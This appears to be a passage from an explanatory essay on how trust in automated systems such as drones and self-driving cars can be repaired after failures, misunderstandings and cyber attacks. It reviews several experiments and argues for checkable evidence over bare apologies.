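After an attack, the response may come from the company instead of the machine. The 2023 study by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested this with 60 people, 54 of whom provided usable data. Participants read a review that gave a self-driving car's cyber security 0.8, 3.3 or 4.8 stars out of 5, and were told that even the lowest-rated car met the legal minimum. They then watched the simulator video in which an attack disrupts the dashboard, and read four statements describing either a good or a bad response by the company.

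The researchers tested each influence on final trust with an F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. A larger value is stronger evidence that the groups really differ.

| Influence | Trust in the company | Trust in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Company's response | F(1,48) = 30.01, significant | F(1,48) = 10.19, significant |
| Earlier security rating | F(2,48) = 0.83, not significant | F(2,48) = 1.01, not significant |

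A good response led to more trust in both the company and the car than a bad one did. Setting the other factors aside, the response accounted for about 38% of the remaining variation in trust in the company (30.01 / [30.01 + 48]) and about 18% of the remaining variation in trust in the car. Small studies tend to exaggerate such percentages.

Security ratings may still matter. The rating significantly affected trust in the car immediately after the attack, before participants learned about the response. Each combination of rating and response had only about nine people. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues call the study underpowered, calculating that they needed 163 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Their later UK experiment reached that number and also found less trust after a bad response.

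Every group in the 2023 study heard from the company, so the study can't show how much a good response repaired trust and how much a bad one did further damage. Participants also read all four statements together, so it is unclear which mattered.

All participants saw the same attack on the same car, yet their trust in the car depended on what the company did next. This can be reasonable, since a responsible company is more likely to fix the weakness. But participants had only a description of the company's conduct and could not check whether the car had become safer.

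### Regaining trust the machine has not earned

The main objection to trust repair is that it can restore trust without improving the machine. If an operator has stopped flying a drone in fog because it fails in those conditions, an apology that persuades the operator to try again does harm. Pak and Rovira's list of peripheral strategies includes gaslighting along with apologies and denials.

A study that compares only average trust could make the wrong response to a failure look better, as the earlier bridge example shows. The drone gets the right picture on 95% of flights in clear air and 40% in fog, and one job in ten is in fog. After a failure, the operator expects it to succeed 60% of the time in any weather. Suppose an apology raises that expectation to 95% in any weather, while an explanation raises it to 95% in clear air and lowers it to 40% in fog. Averaged over all jobs, trust is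 95% after the apology and 89.5% after the explanation, although the explanation left the operator with exactly the right expectations.

Research on data breaches suggests that companies may face a similar temptation. The University of Arkansas' *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?* reports that an apology alone influenced customers' attitudes, while corrective action alone was not effective. Grover, one of the researchers, called corrective action "the bare bones expectation". If customers already assume that a company will fix the problem, they learn little when it announces the fix. A company that considered only customers' attitudes would have more reason to apologise well than to repair the weakness.

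The small average effect in the meta-analysis makes the objection less alarming, though a small effect could still matter in a product that millions of people use. The proposal's defenders can also point to later work, which Pak and Rovira describe, where de Visser and colleagues added trust dampening to the actions a machine could take. In trust dampening, a machine acts to reduce trust, as a drone would if it warned its operator after a lucky success in fog.

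A fair test of any response should therefore include cases where trust should stay low. Researchers could repair the drone for half of the operators, leave it faulty for the rest and give everyone the same apology. If both groups resumed flying in fog, the apology would have increased reliance without helping operators judge the drone. Following Israelsen and Ahmed's argument, the test should measure what operators do as well as the trust they report.

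### After a misunderstanding

If the operator misjudged the machine, the useful response is to correct the operator's mental model and whatever in the design encouraged the mistake. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes recommendations to repair or redesign the system after system and design errors, and to give users explanations and training after user errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that AI errors are typically failures of competence, so explanations should clarify a system's limits instead of offering a generic acknowledgement.

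Researchers have tested parts of this advice. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, all four drones were always right, while for others, one was right only 70% of the time. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

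Without this information, students with one unreliable drone trusted all four about equally. If they had trusted each at the average accuracy of 92.5%, they would have overestimated the unreliable drone by 22.5 percentage points and underestimated each of the others by 7.5. Students who received the information matched their trust more closely to each drone's reliability, but their performance did not improve as much. Knowing which drone was unreliable was apparently not enough for them to use all four well. Because students received the accuracy figures and feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped.

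Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* that communicating a failure is important for calibrating trust, whatever the timing. For the bridge drone, a useful message would include both the reason for the failure, that fog blocks the camera, and how to check visibility at the bridge before launch. Dzindolet and colleagues found that giving only a reason for past errors can raise trust too far.

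Correcting the design is sensible, but the experiments described here did not test whether it repairs trust. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one such correction. It protects customers who never read an explanation, and it would be worth having even if it left their trust unchanged.

### After an attack

An operator whose drone followed false position data needs to know which flights the attack affected, whether other drones are at risk and whether the makers have fixed the weakness. An apology can accompany this information but can't replace it.

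Independently checkable evidence justifies more trust than the company's word. Suppose the operator thinks a fix has a 50% chance of working. If 95% of companies with a working fix would announce success, but so would 90% of companies with a faulty one, an announcement should raise the operator's estimate only to about 51%. If an independent laboratory tests the drone instead, and 95% of working fixes and 10% of faulty ones would pass, a pass should raise the estimate from 50% to about 90%.

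This may help explain why, in Lim and colleagues' experiment, news of a security fix did not significantly raise drivers' trust. The experiment did not include an independent test.

AWS's bulletin after the attack on Amazon Q came closer to what an operator needs, because users could check whether they had installed the affected release. Most users would still have had to trust AWS's account of everything else.

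The evidence for these steps is uneven. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested a generally good company response, and Lim and colleagues tested news of a fix. The recommendation to give operators a checkable account of the damage and independent proof of the repair is based on what operators need in order to decide, not on a trial. A trial could show some operators a fix that passed an outside test and others one that failed. Trust should rise in the first group, and operators in the second should keep their drones on the ground.
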